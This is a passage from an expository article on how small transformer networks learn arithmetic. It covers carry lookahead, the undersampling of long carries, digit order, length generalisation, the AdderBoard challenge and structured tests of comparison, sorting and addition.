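| Answer digit | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The units column turns the three uncertain columns above it into yes, one after another. Each answer digit is then the column's sum plus the resolved carry from its right, modulo 10. The rule with a reach of two columns gives 69003 here, because it doesn't bring the carry as far as the thousands column. If the 7 in the units becomes a 3, the units column also sums to 9 and resolves to no, as do the three columns above it, and the answer is 69999.

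Carry lookahead computes two bits for each column, *yes* and *uncertain*. The rule as stated works through the columns one at a time, but a network with only two layers has to resolve many of them together, as lookahead does.

Quirke and colleagues mapped one 5-digit network in detail, and part of its mechanism looks like a correction to a shorter rule. For one of the middle digits, the network recalculates the carry from the neighbouring column. It uses a value from earlier in the sequence, which takes in more columns, only when the two differ. The researchers suggest that the network learned the short-range calculation early in training and later learned to use the extra information in the other value.

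### Forty-six models

The latest version of the paper covers 46 small models: 16 that only add, 7 that only subtract and 23 that do both. All but one have more than one layer. Each training run used 1 to 4 million fresh problems and took at most an hour. The researchers enriched 60 percent of the training data with rare cases and left the other 40 percent random. To make long carries more common, they changed some digits in one of a problem's two numbers so that those columns summed to 9.

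This recipe doesn't fix the digits below those columns, so some runs receive a carry and others don't. The data therefore don't favor the false rule that every long run carries.

Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. Of the 15 two-layer models that only add, the 13 that add numbers of 5 to 13 digits made at most three errors per million. The 14-digit model made 199 errors per million, and the 15-digit model made 10.

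For the longer numbers, these scores are weak evidence about the longest carries. Nine of the adders made no errors, but at the 95 percent level their true error rate could still be up to 3.7 per million. Carries through six or more sum-to-nine columns occur in only about two of every million random 10-digit sums, so unless the test data was enriched as the training data was, a 10-digit adder that fails on all such carries could still score perfectly. The claim that the networks have a general carry step therefore depends on what the researchers found inside them.

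When they patched a signal involved in the carry from one problem into another, the answer digit changed as the three-valued algorithm predicts. When they varied the carry signal gradually, the part of the network that combines it with the digit sum jumped from one digit to the next. This held for adders of five sizes, from 5 to 13 digits. A 5-digit adder could still add after they disrupted everything except the components on their map.

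The same test exposed a gap in their map of a 6-digit model that both adds and subtracts. When they kept only the mapped components, the model got the sign of subtraction answers right but some of the digits wrong. Several heads carried the same information about borrowing, so removing any one of them had almost no effect, and the ablation study missed them all. Putting back about ten of these components restored subtraction accuracy to at least 94 percent, while adding a similar number of random components made little difference. Patching the group of heads together changed the answer digit every time, and matched control patches never did.

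Quirke and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. They ran the full set of interventions on four models. For the others, they rely on an automated search and on ablation, despite having just demonstrated its weakness. They show that a resolved carry reaches the right place and changes the answer, but not that any one head picks out the column that decides the carry. They could not determine where the running carry comes from in the larger models. They used one seed per model to test whether the mapped parts are sufficient.

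Even with those limits, the interventions are good evidence that the two-layer networks compute a value that depends on distant carries and use it in the answer.

### A minus sign in front of zero

The models failed differently on subtraction. When the two numbers were identical, they wrote −000000 instead of +000000, getting only the sign wrong.

The sign comes first in the answer, so the network has to decide which number is larger before it writes any digits. Suppose it has learned to write a plus if the first number is larger at the first digit where the two differ, and a minus otherwise. That rule is correct for every pair of different numbers. It fails only when no digit differs, and random training data hardly ever include such a pair. With 6-digit numbers, a random pair is identical once in a million, so a run on 4 million problems would contain about four examples. (At least one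 of the models also starts guessing the sign after reading a single digit, since a first number that begins with 8 or 9 is probably the larger.)

Quirke and colleagues raised the frequency of identical pairs from 0.0001 percent to 0.6 percent of the data, and the error went away, which looks like clear evidence of undersampling. The network seems to have learned something about equality and probably didn't just memorize the new examples, because even 4 million training problems would include only about 24,000 of the million possible identical pairs.

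The overall accuracy figures would not have revealed any of this. A million random 6-digit subtractions include about one case of a number subtracted from itself, so the failure adds at most about one error per million.

More examples fixed the sign error, but in the one-layer adder they only made training faster. Every model that subtracts had at least two layers and the failing adder had one, so this difference doesn't establish that sign errors come from the data and carry errors from the architecture. The two-layer adders also trained on enriched data, which Quirke and colleagues say lowered their models' loss, so good addition may have required both the second layer and the enriched data.

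### One-layer adders on AdderBoard

If one layer were too few for addition in general, no one-layer transformer could add. In 2026, dozens of people tried to build the smallest transformer that adds. Dimitris Papailiopoulos had asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer that adds 10-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Their networks had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (adjustable numbers). He then opened the problem to everyone as a challenge called AdderBoard, with separate rankings for trained networks and networks with hand-set weights.

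As of April 2026, 18 of the 19 trained entries and 16 of the 21 hand-set ones had a single layer. Papailiopoulos notes that among trained models of the same size, one layer did better than two. Zarechnev and Claude (2026), in *MicroAdder*, describe a one-layer network that learned to add with 57 parameters. (Claude is the AI model that helped with the project.) Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI research agent produced a 5-parameter adder with one attention layer.

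The official test has 10,000 random sums and 10 edge cases, including the extreme values and the longest carry chains. The pass mark is a lenient 99 percent. An adder that checks only three columns for a carry would fail about 31 of the random sums and at most 10 edge cases, so it would pass easily. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* gives the rules for a separate contest with the same test design. A model needs 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010 to qualify there, so it could do so while failing every edge case.

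A score of 99.9 percent is therefore no evidence that an entry handles long carries. Getting all 10,010 problems right is evidence that it does, mostly because of the ten edge cases. Entrants can check their networks against these public cases as often as they like, but the networks are small, and 57 parameters leave little room for a table of special cases.

The table shows some of the entries. "Double" means double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number instead of about 7.

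| Parameters | Entrant | Weights | Layers | Digit order | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | lokimorty | set by hand | 1 | not listed | not listed | 100% |
| 33 | fblissjr | set by hand | 1 | not listed | double | 100% |
| 36 | alexlitz | set by hand | 2 | leading digit first | double | 100% |
| 57 | Zarechnev and Claude | trained | 1 | units first | not listed | 100% |
| 62 | tbukic | trained | 1 | not listed | not listed | 100% |
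| 234 | JackCai1206 | trained | 1 | units first | not listed | 99.91% |
| 1,644 | Papailiopoulos, with Codex | trained | 1 | units first | not listed | 99.04% |
| 6,080 | Papailiopoulos, with Claude Code | trained | 2 | not listed | not listed | 100% |

These results are self-reported. Papailiopoulos says he verifies submissions before he lists them, but the 57-parameter network was not on the April list. Zarechnev, writing as evindor on the project's code page, calls his write-up a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper".

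Digit order matters most for the comparison with the 5-digit adder. When the units are written first, a network needs only the current column and the previous one to write each digit. The previous column produced a carry exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of that column's two input digits. In 555+446, the units sum to 11 and the network writes 1, which is smaller than 11, so there is a carry. The tens sum to 9, and with the carry the network writes 0, which is smaller than 9, so there is another carry. The same happens in the hundreds. One round of attention can fetch all the digits this rule needs, because the last digit written is already part of the input.

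A carry through nine columns then repeats the same small step nine times, and that step is common in random tests. In 10,000 random 10-digit sums, a carry reaches a column whose digits add up to nine more than 4,000 times. A perfect score on random sums is therefore much stronger evidence that such a network handles long carries than it is for one that has to look ahead.

Ganesan's adder passes carries only through the digits it has already written, so it has to write the units digit first. Zarechnev and Claude are less clear about how theirs handles carries. They say that a one-layer network can't pass carries through its earlier outputs and has to look ahead at the input digits. That is true when the leading digit comes first, but their network writes the units digit first, so those outputs are available. Later in the write-up, they describe the 57-parameter version as passing carries through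 its earlier outputs.

So one layer is enough to add 10-digit numbers, and ordinary training can find the weights, at least when the units come first. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether one layer can learn to add with the leading digit first, because the only entry known to use that order has two layers and hand-set weights.

That entry, which its creator describes in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, doesn't compute carries. It multiplies each digit by its power of ten and uses attention to add the results into a single number. Then it subtracts the digits it has already written and, at each position but the last, picks the largest digit whose value at that position doesn't exceed what is left. For 555+446 it starts from 1001, writes 1 for the thousands, has 1 left, and so writes 0, 0 and 1. Long carries are no harder for it than short ones. But one signal has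 to hold at least 11 decimal digits, and ordinary single-precision numbers hold about 7. Its creator doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method.

The same idea suggests that a single layer could add numbers and output the leading digit first. A column receives a carry exactly when the parts of the two numbers to its right add up to at least the column's place value. In 555 + 446, the hundreds column receives a carry because 55 + 46 = 101, which is at least 100. One attention head could compute that total if it gave each column ten times the weight of the column to its right. For 5-digit numbers, the network would have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000. Single precision can represent that difference of one part in 100,000, but the feed-forward layer would need a very sharp threshold, and small errors would make the addition fail.

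If that is right, the one-layer adder's architecture does not strictly prevent it from handling long carries. Weights that add correctly may exist, but training is very unlikely to reach them. Quirke and colleagues found only that, with the leading digit first and three to five heads, their training did not teach a one-layer network to handle long carries, even when they gave it more examples of them.

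### A carry-heavy curriculum

Whether a small network learns to add depends partly on its random seed. In Zarechnev and Claude's runs, a network first learned to get 50 to 70 percent of individual digits right, but almost no complete answers. Then, over a few thousand steps, its exact-match accuracy jumped from 0 to over 90 percent. With a 75-parameter network, only about one seed in ten made that jump.

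They already used extra problems with long carries, which made up 30 percent of the training data. Their program removed these problems when the share of correct digits passed 90 percent and restored them when it fell. At higher shares of long carries, this rule made accuracy oscillate, rising until the program removed the problems and then falling until the program restored them.

The new curriculum starts with 80 percent carry-heavy problems and reduces their share to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With it, a 74-parameter network learned to add on all three seeds tried. The 57-parameter network was trained the same way, and its accuracy jumped at step 44,000, just as the last of the extra carry-heavy problems were being phased out.

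They describe this as an improvement from about 10 percent of seeds to 100 percent. Some improvement is very likely, since a method that works 10 percent of the time would succeed on three seeds out of three only once in a thousand tries. But three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 percent. The share of carry-heavy problems, the rule for removing them, and one constraint on the network also all changed at once. The old mixture was already 30 percent carry-heavy, so a shortage of those problems can't have been the main obstacle. Keeping them in the training mixture long enough may have mattered more than adding more of them.

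Networks of almost this size had occasionally learned to add under the old curriculum, so the new curriculum made it easier to find a solution that was already within reach. In Quirke and colleagues' one-layer network, adding more long carries to the training data sped up training but did not remove the errors. Digit order is the most likely reason for the difference, because writing the units first removes the need to look ahead. A direct test would be to retrain the 5-digit network on the same enriched data, with the reversal of the answer's digits as the only change.

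## Adders tested on numbers longer than those in training

Zhou and colleagues compared the two digit orders by training six-layer transformers in each order, only on shorter sums, and then testing them on 50-digit sums.

To add a column, a network must first find the column's two digits, which in a longer number may sit at positions it has never used. It can therefore get an answer wrong through position handling, by adding the wrong digits, or through carry resolution, by adding the right digits but getting a carry wrong. It can also make scattered errors even if it does both steps correctly almost everywhere. An exact-match score doesn't show which of these three kinds of error occurred.

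### One sum in both orders

In 27486 + 12517 = 40003, the units sum to 13 and produce a carry. The carry passes through three columns whose digits each sum to nine, then raises the leading column's sum, 2 + 1, from 3 to 4.

| Step | Forward output | Reverse output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, because 2 + 1 = 3 and a carry arrives from four columns away | 3, because 6 + 7 = 13 |
| 2 | 0, because 7 + 2 = 9 and the 4 shows that a carry came through | 0, because 8 + 1 = 9 and the last column summed to 13 |
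| 3 | 0, because 4 + 5 = 9 and the last 0 shows the same | 0, because 4 + 5 = 9 and the last column summed to 9 but its digit is 0 |
| 4 | 0, because 8 + 1 = 9, as in step 3 | 0, because 7 + 2 = 9, as in step 3 |
| 5 | 3, because 6 + 7 = 13 | 4, because 2 + 1 = 3 and the last column summed to 9 but its digit is 0 |

With forward output, the network must follow the carry all the way from the units column before it can write the leading 4. If the final 7 were a 3, the answer would be 39999. The two-layer adders used a three-valued carry to do this over a fixed number of columns, but in a 50-digit sum the carry may pass through 49 columns.

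When a model writes the sum in reverse, starting with the units digit as the one-layer adders do, each step needs to look back only one column, even in a 50-digit sum.

### Finding the right digits

Neither order helps if the network can't line up the digits. When Zhou and colleagues used plain digits, their networks did no better than chance on sums five or more digits longer than those in training.

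They fixed this with index hints, which are labels placed before the digits. Digits in the same column share a label, so 54+37=91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>a9b1 in forward order and a5b4+a3b7>b1a9 in reverse order. To find the digits in a column, the network locates earlier copies of that column's label and retrieves the digit after each one, a kind of lookup that transformers learn easily.

Transformers have the same difficulty copying strings, which involves no arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues' networks learned to copy strings of up to 40 symbols and then copied strings of 50 perfectly, provided no symbol occurred twice. They failed on longer strings made from only two symbols. The last symbol copied marks the network's place in the string only if it occurs nowhere else.

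Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, used a control experiment to separate position handling from carrying. Their networks produce all the answer digits at once, so output order does not affect the results. They trained on numbers of up to 5 digits and compared two ways of encoding position. Absolute encoding gives each place in the sequence its own learned signal, while relative encoding represents the distance between two tokens. All the networks added 5-digit numbers perfectly. The best absolute network scored 3.1 percent on 6-digit sums, and every absolute network scored 0 on 10-digit sums. The best relative networks scored 98.3 percent at 15 digits but 21.3 percent at 20.

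Relative encoding might have helped by making it easier to pass a carry to a neighbouring column. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on addition without carries, in which 99 and 35 give 24. The network with absolute encoding still failed, scoring 5.3 percent at 6 digits and 0 percent at 10. It usually got the five leftmost digits right, which were in the positions it had trained on, and got the later ones wrong. Carries therefore can't explain its failure. The network with relative encoding scored 90.5 percent at 10 digits and 78.1 percent at 20, so it also got about a fifth of the 20-digit answers wrong, because of position handling or scattered errors.

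Adding longer examples to the training data can fix position handling, but perhaps only for the lengths added. Jelassi and colleagues tried this on multiplication by 3-digit numbers, where relative encoding alone had not been enough. After they replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with products of 35-digit numbers, the network multiplied 35-digit numbers with close to 100 percent accuracy but did not learn any of the lengths in between. When they added examples of even lengths only, it learned only even lengths. Undersampling explains these failures, but they also show that the network had not learned a method that works for every length.

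### Carries longer than any in training

With index hints, Zhou and colleagues' networks handled 50-digit sums of random numbers in both forward and reverse order. Results for the two orders differed only on the hard-carry test. Most of the 20 reverse-order runs scored perfectly on that test once the training numbers reached a little over 40 digits, while the forward-order networks did not generalize to its longer sums at all.

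That makes position handling an unlikely cause of the forward failure. Long carries were also almost absent from the training data. Zhou and colleagues trained on roughly five million sums (30,000 batches of 64 sequences, each with room for a few sums). By the earlier formula, the longest carry chain among them probably passed through seven or eight columns, while the test required a chain through 49.

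Balanced carry sampling fills this gap by making long carry chains as common as short ones. It also varies each chain's position in the number. After training on these sums, the forward networks passed the hard-carry test at 50 digits.

The chains in that test are longer than any in the enriched training data, because the training numbers are shorter. Memorizing the training chains would not be enough to handle them, so the original model failed because it lacked a step that better data could teach. The test numbers are only somewhat longer than the longest training numbers, so it is less clear whether the new step works on much longer ones.

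The hard-carry test also has no matching sums in which the digit pairs each add to 9 but no carry starts, such as 381+618=999. A network that adds a carry to every long run of such pairs, whether or not one is due, could therefore still pass.

Jelassi and colleagues sorted a network's addition mistakes by the carries in each sum. The network got 57 percent of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them in a row, and having more carries or longer runs of them made no further difference.

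The first of these findings is weaker than it sounds. Fewer than one random 20-digit sum in a thousand has under three carries, and only about 1.5 percent have no two carries in a row, so nearly all failures on random sums would meet both conditions whatever their cause. The second finding is more useful, because a network with a short reach, like the one-layer adder, should do worse as chains get longer, and this one didn't. But two carries in a row don't always form a chain, since each column may start its own carry, so counting consecutive carries is a poor substitute for counting the sum-to-nine columns that a carry passes through.

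The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the two highest places. Together with the flat error rate, this suggests that the unfamiliar high places in long numbers caused more errors than long carries did.

### Scattered single-digit errors

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues (a different Zhou) trained models on reverse addition, using 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. They combined index hints with a more flexible relative encoding. During training, they drew the position numbers at random from a larger range so that the positions in longer sums would not be new to the model. The best of ten runs got over 98 percent of 100-digit sums right.

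Without the hints, the networks again mishandled positions. Those trained on 10-digit sums often added together digits next to the correct ones when given 11-digit sums. Placing the two digits of each column side by side did not help, because the networks then wrote answers in positions next to the correct ones.

With the hints in place, errors were about equally common with and without a carry. Carries are therefore not the main problem for these networks, though random sums contain too few long chains of carries to show much about how the networks handle them. After leaving out two runs that got almost nothing right, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that over 90 percent of wrong 100-digit answers had exactly one wrong digit. In all the runs taken together, the wrong digits were spread fairly evenly across the answer.

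One would expect isolated errors from a reverse adder that has learned the carry rule but occasionally makes a mistake. In nine columns out of ten, the two input digits alone determine the outgoing carry, so a wrong answer digit there does not make the next one wrong.

Slips also make accuracy fall with length, even if the network is no worse at any single column. If each digit goes wrong independently with probability ε, the chance of a perfect answer to an n-digit sum is about

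(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

An adder that makes independent errors on one digit in a thousand will get 96 percent of 40-digit sums right and 90 percent of 100-digit sums. To get 98 percent of 100-digit sums right, it can make only about one error per 5,000 digits. A gradual decline in accuracy with length is therefore weak evidence that the adder is missing a step of the algorithm.

But independent slips don't explain all the errors. They would leave 90 percent of wrong answers with a single wrong digit only if the network got at least about 80 percent of the sums right. In a run with much lower accuracy, more answers should have two or three wrong digits. Some of the weaker runs may instead have one bad position, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues found individual networks that erred at particular positions. Errors can look evenly spread across many networks even if each network has a regular fault.

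Accuracy on longer numbers depended heavily on the random seed. Ten runs with the same data in the same order, differing only in their initial weights, all had training losses near zero and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. At 100 digits, their accuracy ranged from near-perfect to poor, and it also rose and fell during training. Changing the order of the data had a similar effect. As with the Neural GPU, several different solutions fit the same training sums.

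Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that forward output did worse than reversed output with every position encoding they tried. The best forward networks declined beyond 60 digits, which they attribute to longer carries. This explanation is doubtful if the test numbers are random, because the longest carry chain in a random sum hardly grows between 60 and 100 digits, typically passing through one or two columns at both lengths. Trouble with positions, or a carry mechanism that depends on position, would explain the decline better.

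### Training on the network's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, relied on the fact that a trained adder can often add numbers one digit longer than those in its training data. They used no index hints or position encoding.

For reverse addition, the network first trained on two million correctly answered sums of 1 to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 sums of 17 digits and was trained further on a mixture of the original sums and its own answers. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. No one checked the new answers, yet the network reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits.

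The original data therefore trained the network well enough to begin, but the network still needed examples with slightly longer numbers. This is much like undersampling, except that the network supplied the extra answers itself.

Forward addition was less stable. When training started with sums of 1 to 10 digits, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds because wrong answers entered the training data and produced more wrong answers. Many of the wrong answers were too short, and when Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were clearly shorter than the longest in the same batch, accuracy stayed above 98 percent up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

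That figure is weak evidence about how the model handles long carries, because the procedure draws its numbers at random. In 70-digit sums, a forward adder that checks only three columns for a carry would score about 97 percent, and one that checks four would score 99.7 percent.

Self-training is also a poor way to teach long carries. If the network gets a long carry chain wrong, its answer usually still has about the right number of digits, so the length filter keeps it. Lee and colleagues found that repeated training on wrong answers reinforced them. Accuracy fell in later rounds on 19-digit sums whose answers in the training data were wrong. The network memorized these mistakes but could still improve on longer sums, and after 20 rounds it tolerated a surprising number of them. Balanced carry sampling doesn't have this problem because a program supplies the correct answers.

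In the error analysis, the networks dropped digits, mostly near the end of the answer, and the digits they got wrong were most often off by one. Dropped digits point to a problem with position handling, since the network fails to track where the number ends. Off-by-one errors are harder to attribute, because they can come from a missed or invented carry or from a small mistake in adding two digits.

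### Training on every two-digit sum

When training data is random, a network may fail because it never saw some combination of digits. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, ruled this out for numbers from 0 to 99 by training on all 10,000 ordered pairs. The networks are tiny, with one layer in most experiments, and write the leading digit first. Each problem has a fixed format, such as 49+07=056.

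These sums contain all 200 local rules of addition, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. A program that only collects the rules from 80 percent of the sums answers the other 20 percent perfectly, so testing on randomly held-out sums can't show that a network has learned more than these rules. Yet the networks failed almost completely on 3-digit numbers. Long carry chains can't be the reason, since a carry passes through two columns whose digits add up to nine in only about one in 200 random 3-digit sums.

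The first obstacle was the layout of the numbers. When Shintani wrote the same small sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, exact-match accuracy fell from 92 percent to 0.08 percent. The failure was in how the model handled position. Other position encodings improved some individual digits but left exact-match accuracy near zero. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44 percent but lowered accuracy on the original format to 59 percent.

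Even with both layouts, the networks failed on genuine 3-digit sums such as 201+760=0961. No sum in the training range exceeds 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 when the tens produce a carry and 0 otherwise. A network can therefore get every training sum right by using the hundreds digit only to record that carry, without adding the hundreds digits of the inputs. For 201+760, such a network would write 0 in the hundreds place instead of 9.

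Shintani tested this by comparing the network's scores for the two candidate digits, and the flag digit scored much higher than the correct one. Extra training on sums that targeted this confusion reversed the ranking, while the same amount of training on repeated old data did not. The network had lacked a step because the training range never required it. Exhaustive data rules out gaps inside that range, but this step was needed only for numbers outside it.

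Fixing the flag exposed a third problem. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the targeted data raised the share of answers with the top two digits right from almost nothing to 69 percent, but only 5 percent of those answers also had both lower digits right. Shintani then gave networks with the repaired flag different extra data in equal amounts. The table shows their exact-match accuracy on 3-digit sums.

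| Extra data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31% | 42% | 39% |
| Upper digits only | 33% | 41% | 38% |
| Lower digits only | 40% | 51% | 47% |
| Lower digits after the correct upper digits | 54% | 70% | 59% |

Practice on the upper digits hardly helped, and practice on the lower digits helped most when the correct upper digits came first. The networks apparently had trouble with continuing correctly after an unfamiliar beginning rather than with adding the lower columns. The ranking was the same for a two-layer network, which reached 72 to 75 percent with the best data.

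The first network missed 8 percent of the 2-digit problems it had trained on, and the one trained on both layouts missed 41 percent. This limits the conclusions about length, because some of their errors on 3-digit sums may come from the networks' small size instead.

In the two-layer network, 95 to 97 percent of the wrong answers that began with the right two digits were wrong only in the tens. The tens digit tends to be too low when that column produces no carry and too high when it does. Shintani describes this as a systematic error that depends on carrying, but random mistakes would produce the same pattern. In random sums, the correct tens digit averages about 6 when the column produces no carry and about 3 when it does, so a wrong digit chosen at random will usually be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

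Data aimed at the tens error raised average accuracy on sums that carry into the thousands from 66 to 82 percent, and it beat the control in nine of ten seeds. A shortage of suitable examples is therefore a likely cause of many of these errors, whether or not they follow a carry rule.

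## Comparing, sorting and adding numbers that share digits

Random pairs of numbers seldom share their leading digits, just as they seldom produce long carry chains. To find the larger of 5293 and 5241, a network has to compare the tens digits, because the first two digits match. In most random pairs, comparing the thousands digits is enough. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to compare, sort and add numbers, then tested them on inputs with related digits. Their standard network has six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, and it reads and writes numbers one digit at a time.

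### Balancing pairs by their shared digits

If two numbers are drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999, their thousands digits match with probability 1/9, and each later digit matches with probability 1/10. The first two digits therefore both match in one pair in 90, the first three in one in 900, and all four in one in 9,000. Zhao and colleagues trained on 45,000 pairs. If these had been drawn uniformly, about 50 would have shared their first three digits, including about five pairs of identical numbers.

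Zhao and colleagues divided the training pairs into five equal groups. In group k, with k from 0 to 4, the two numbers share their first k digits and the rest are random. Group 2 might contain the pair 9247 and 9205. Group 4 contains only pairs of identical numbers, for which the right answer is "=".

The network's errors on contrast pairs, which differ in exactly one digit (such as 3590 and 3520), rose for a while as it learned to answer "=", then fell again. The same temporary rise occurred with two more seeds. On test pairs built like the training pairs, accuracy improved in all five groups at the same time, so this test would not have exposed the problem.

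Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to competition between two partly learned skills, comparing digits and recognizing equal numbers. The way they balanced the data may have made this worse. The table gives the expected number of each kind of pair among 45,000 training examples.

| Where the two numbers differ | Uniform pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the thousands | 40 | 8 |
| Only in the hundreds | 45 | 90 |
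| Only in the tens | 45 | 900 |
| Only in the units | 45 | 9,000 |
| Nowhere | 5 | 10,000 |

Balancing made identical pairs 2,000 times more common, but it made pairs that differ only in the thousands five times rarer. When the last three digits of a balanced training pair match, "=" is the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. A network that treats matching lower digits as a sign of equality will therefore make almost no errors in training, yet it will answer "=" for 9157 and 1157. (The subtracting networks had the opposite problem, since they had seen almost no identical pairs.)

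Errors on contrast pairs rose temporarily, then fell with further training on the same data. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the model permanently lacks a step or that the training data undersampled these pairs.

### Answers made from pieces of two numbers

In the sorting task, the network reads four numbers and writes them in ascending order. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999, it sorted random lists perfectly but did badly on two kinds of list. When all four numbers had the same first three digits, its accuracy at ordering the last digits stayed around 70 percent. When each number had a different number of digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920, its accuracy was below 10 percent.

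Both kinds of list are rare in uniform data. About one random list in 185 contains at least two 4-digit numbers with the same first three digits, and about one in 57,000 contains numbers of four different lengths. Zhao and colleagues used 100,000 training lists for sorting, of which about two would contain numbers of four different lengths. Undersampling is a natural explanation for both failures.

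They therefore changed the training lists. Each number was now equally likely to have three or four digits, and lists whose four numbers shared at least zero, one or two leading digits appeared in equal proportions. The network learned the lengths early, then most of the digit comparisons in parallel, and the fourth digit later. Its final error rate on lists of this kind was 1.7 percent.

It still made a strange kind of error on lists such as

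1000, 6589, 6682, 9999.

This list is already in order, so the network only has to copy it. The hundreds digits of the middle numbers, 5 and 6, correctly put 6589 first, but their units digits, 9 and 2, suggest the opposite order. In what Zhao and colleagues call a mixing error, the network swaps or repeats parts of the two numbers. A swap of the units digits, for example, would give

1000, 6582, 6689, 9999.

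The result is in ascending order, but neither middle number was in the input.

The network made mixing errors on 6.63 percent of lists where the two digit cues conflict and 3.61 percent of lists where they agree, such as 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999. Both rates are well above the 1.7 percent error rate on ordinary test lists. They varied by about half a percentage point over the last ten checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), so the difference between them is unlikely to be noise within that run. Zhao and colleagues do not report error bars across seeds.

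The training data were already balanced for closeness, so a general shortage of close numbers can't easily explain these errors. But that balancing controls only the leading digits. By a rough calculation, about 2 percent of the training lists, or around 2,000, contain a pair of 4-digit numbers such as 6589 and 6682, where the first and third digits match and the number with the larger second digit has the smaller fourth digit. The network had therefore seen many such pairs, but more might still help. Retraining with a larger share of these lists would test this.

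In a further experiment that better indicates the cause, Zhao and colleagues varied whether the first and third digits of the middle numbers matched, while keeping the conflict between the second and fourth digits.

| Example list | First digits | Third digits | Mixing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999 | match | match | 6.63% |
| 1000, 6589, 7682, 9999 | differ | match | 3.61% |
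| 1000, 6589, 6672, 9999 | match | differ | 0.0% |
| 1000, 6589, 5672, 9999 | differ | differ | 0.0% |

Changing 6682 to 6672 removes the errors, even though the network still has to decide the order by comparing 5 with 6 in the hundreds place. If it couldn't make that comparison, it should fail on both lists, so the fault is more likely to be in copying. After writing 658, the network has to copy the 9 from 6589, but 6682 also has an 8 in third place, followed by a 2. Zhou and colleagues' networks lost their place in a similar way when they copied strings with repeated symbols.

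This would also explain why conflicting units digits make performance worse. A network that partly confuses digit positions may pick the number with the smaller units digit as the smaller number, which helps only when that number really is smaller.

The error rates are hard to interpret because, by default, Zhao and colleagues sample each digit from the network's predicted probabilities, after adjusting them somewhat in favor of the more likely digits. The network can therefore write a wrong digit even when it gives the right one a higher probability. An error rate of 6.63 percent could mean that it gives the wrong digit a high probability on a few lists or a small probability on all of them. Always choosing the most likely digit would distinguish these possibilities. Zhao and colleagues did this for addition and found a similar learning order.

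More training removed some mixing errors. Repeated pieces gradually disappeared, but swaps leveled off at around 6 percent of the conflicting lists.

### Three structured tests of addition

For addition, Zhao and colleagues trained separate networks on sums of two, three and four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. The networks wrote the units digit first. Zhao and colleagues selected checkpoints with over 97 percent accuracy on random sums and gave them three structured tests:

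- In the maximal-carry test, every column passes on the largest carry possible, which is 1 with two operands and 3 with four.
- In the correlated-operand test, all operands have the same hundreds and tens digits.
- In the boundary-sum test, the total is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000.

| Test | Example | Two operands | Three operands | Four operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal carries | 999 + 999 = 1998 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
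| Correlated operands | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 = 1260 | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Boundary sums | 928 + 724 + 349 = 2001 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The networks remain largely accurate on all three tests. Accuracy falls as the number of operands grows, but some of that decline may occur on random sums too, since the selection rule ensures only that each network exceeds 97 percent accuracy on them.

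About 13 percent of random two-operand sums have a carry out of every column, and most of those columns would produce one without a carry from the column to their right, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence about carry chains. With four operands, only about one random sum in 9,400 has a carry of 3, the largest possible, out of every column. A million training examples would contain about a hundred such sums.

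Sums with four correlated operands are much rarer, at about one in a million random sums. The training data probably contained hardly any, yet the network got 97 percent of such sums right. Adding similar numbers takes no extra steps, so rarity alone should do little harm.

For two operands, boundary sums test carry chains better than maximal carries. When the total is 999, every column must sum to nine. In most problems with totals from 1000 to 1002, a carry must pass from the units through two sum-to-nine columns. If the test problems are spread evenly over totals from 998 to 1002, about 48 percent contain such a chain, and another 38 percent contain a run of at least two sum-to-nine columns that receives no carry. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' hard-carry test, this test therefore penalizes both networks that drop carries and networks that add false ones.

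The two-operand network gets 1.97 percent of the boundary sums wrong, about 200 times its error rate on maximal carries. But a network that could not pass a carry through two columns that each sum to nine would get about half of them wrong, so this one seems able to pass the carry but occasionally makes errors.

### Learning the strongest correlations first

Zhao and colleagues' networks learned the digits of four-operand sums from the thousands down to the units, the opposite of how people usually learn to add. They did so even when they had to write the units first. The same order appeared with two other seeds and in larger networks.

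The proposed explanation is that models first learn the input-output correlations that are easiest to detect. If one operand has a 9 in the hundreds place, the total is likely to be larger, which helps predict its thousands digit. A 9 in one operand's units place doesn't help predict the total's units digit, because the other three operands make every digit equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let a₁ be the hundreds digit of one operand and e₀ the thousands digit of the total. Let aᵢ and eᵢ be an input digit and the answer digit in the same column, and cᵢ₋₁ the carry out of that column. They prove that, for uniform operands,

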